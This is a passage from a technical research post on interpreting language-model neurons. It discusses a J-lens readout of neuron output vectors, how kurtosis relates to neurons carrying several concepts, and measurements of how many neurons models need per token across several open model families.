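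$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

where $h_{l,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ at position $t$, and the average runs over prompts, positions $t$, and positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. To read a neuron, one puts its output vector in place of $h_l$.

After the last layer, $J_l$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the J-lens and the plain projection rank tokens in the same order, apart from the normalisation. Earlier in the model, the rankings can differ a lot. A middle-layer neuron could have a plain projection that looks like noise, with a kurtosis near 3, and still have a clear J-lens readout because later layers turn its output into related words. So we can't use the 1 percent figure to estimate how often a plain projection with high kurtosis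 contains two concepts.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This makes it more plausible that a middle-layer neuron can be read in vocabulary terms at all. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they selected neurons partly by their J-lens readouts and found that these neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods do. This is some causal evidence that the selected neurons have coherent effects, but it doesn't show that typical neurons do.

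The 1 percent figure is hard to reconcile with ROTATE's account of output vectors. In one Gemma neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues found output channels for riding, parenting and mechanics, and the neuron would write all of them every time it fires. If such channels usually had a noticeable effect, neurons would contribute unrelated concepts at once far more often. Most channels may be too weak to stand out in the whole vector.

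Noise in the J-lens could also hide a second concept. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their improved lens mostly discards groups of positions that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious tokens.

### Sparse in which sense?

Much of the argument about neurons in 2026 concerned sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits directly in neurons. Tigges and colleagues found that a model can do without most of its weaker activations. Both results concern how many neurons matter for a computation, whereas kurtosis reflects how many tokens a neuron affects.

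inneratom-ai questioned how far the result of Tigges and colleagues generalises, since it came from one model. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without experts), from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rose.

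| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse if we count its always-active expert. Their rule then keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent, although ranking all of these neurons together lowers the required share to 12 percent.

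In two mixture-of-experts models, the strongest activations of an expert's neurons fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the model's router sends to that expert. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model from the original study, where routing depends much less on the token.

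These results weaken the claim that large models need only a few neurons at a time, but they don't test whether each neuron represents one concept. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if all of them were monosemantic, and their projections could have any kurtosis. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of Cammarata's 90 percent estimate. If the study included neurons across the full range of kurtosis, and raters didn't know the kurtosis values, it could directly test whether unrelated concepts become rarer as kurtosis rises.
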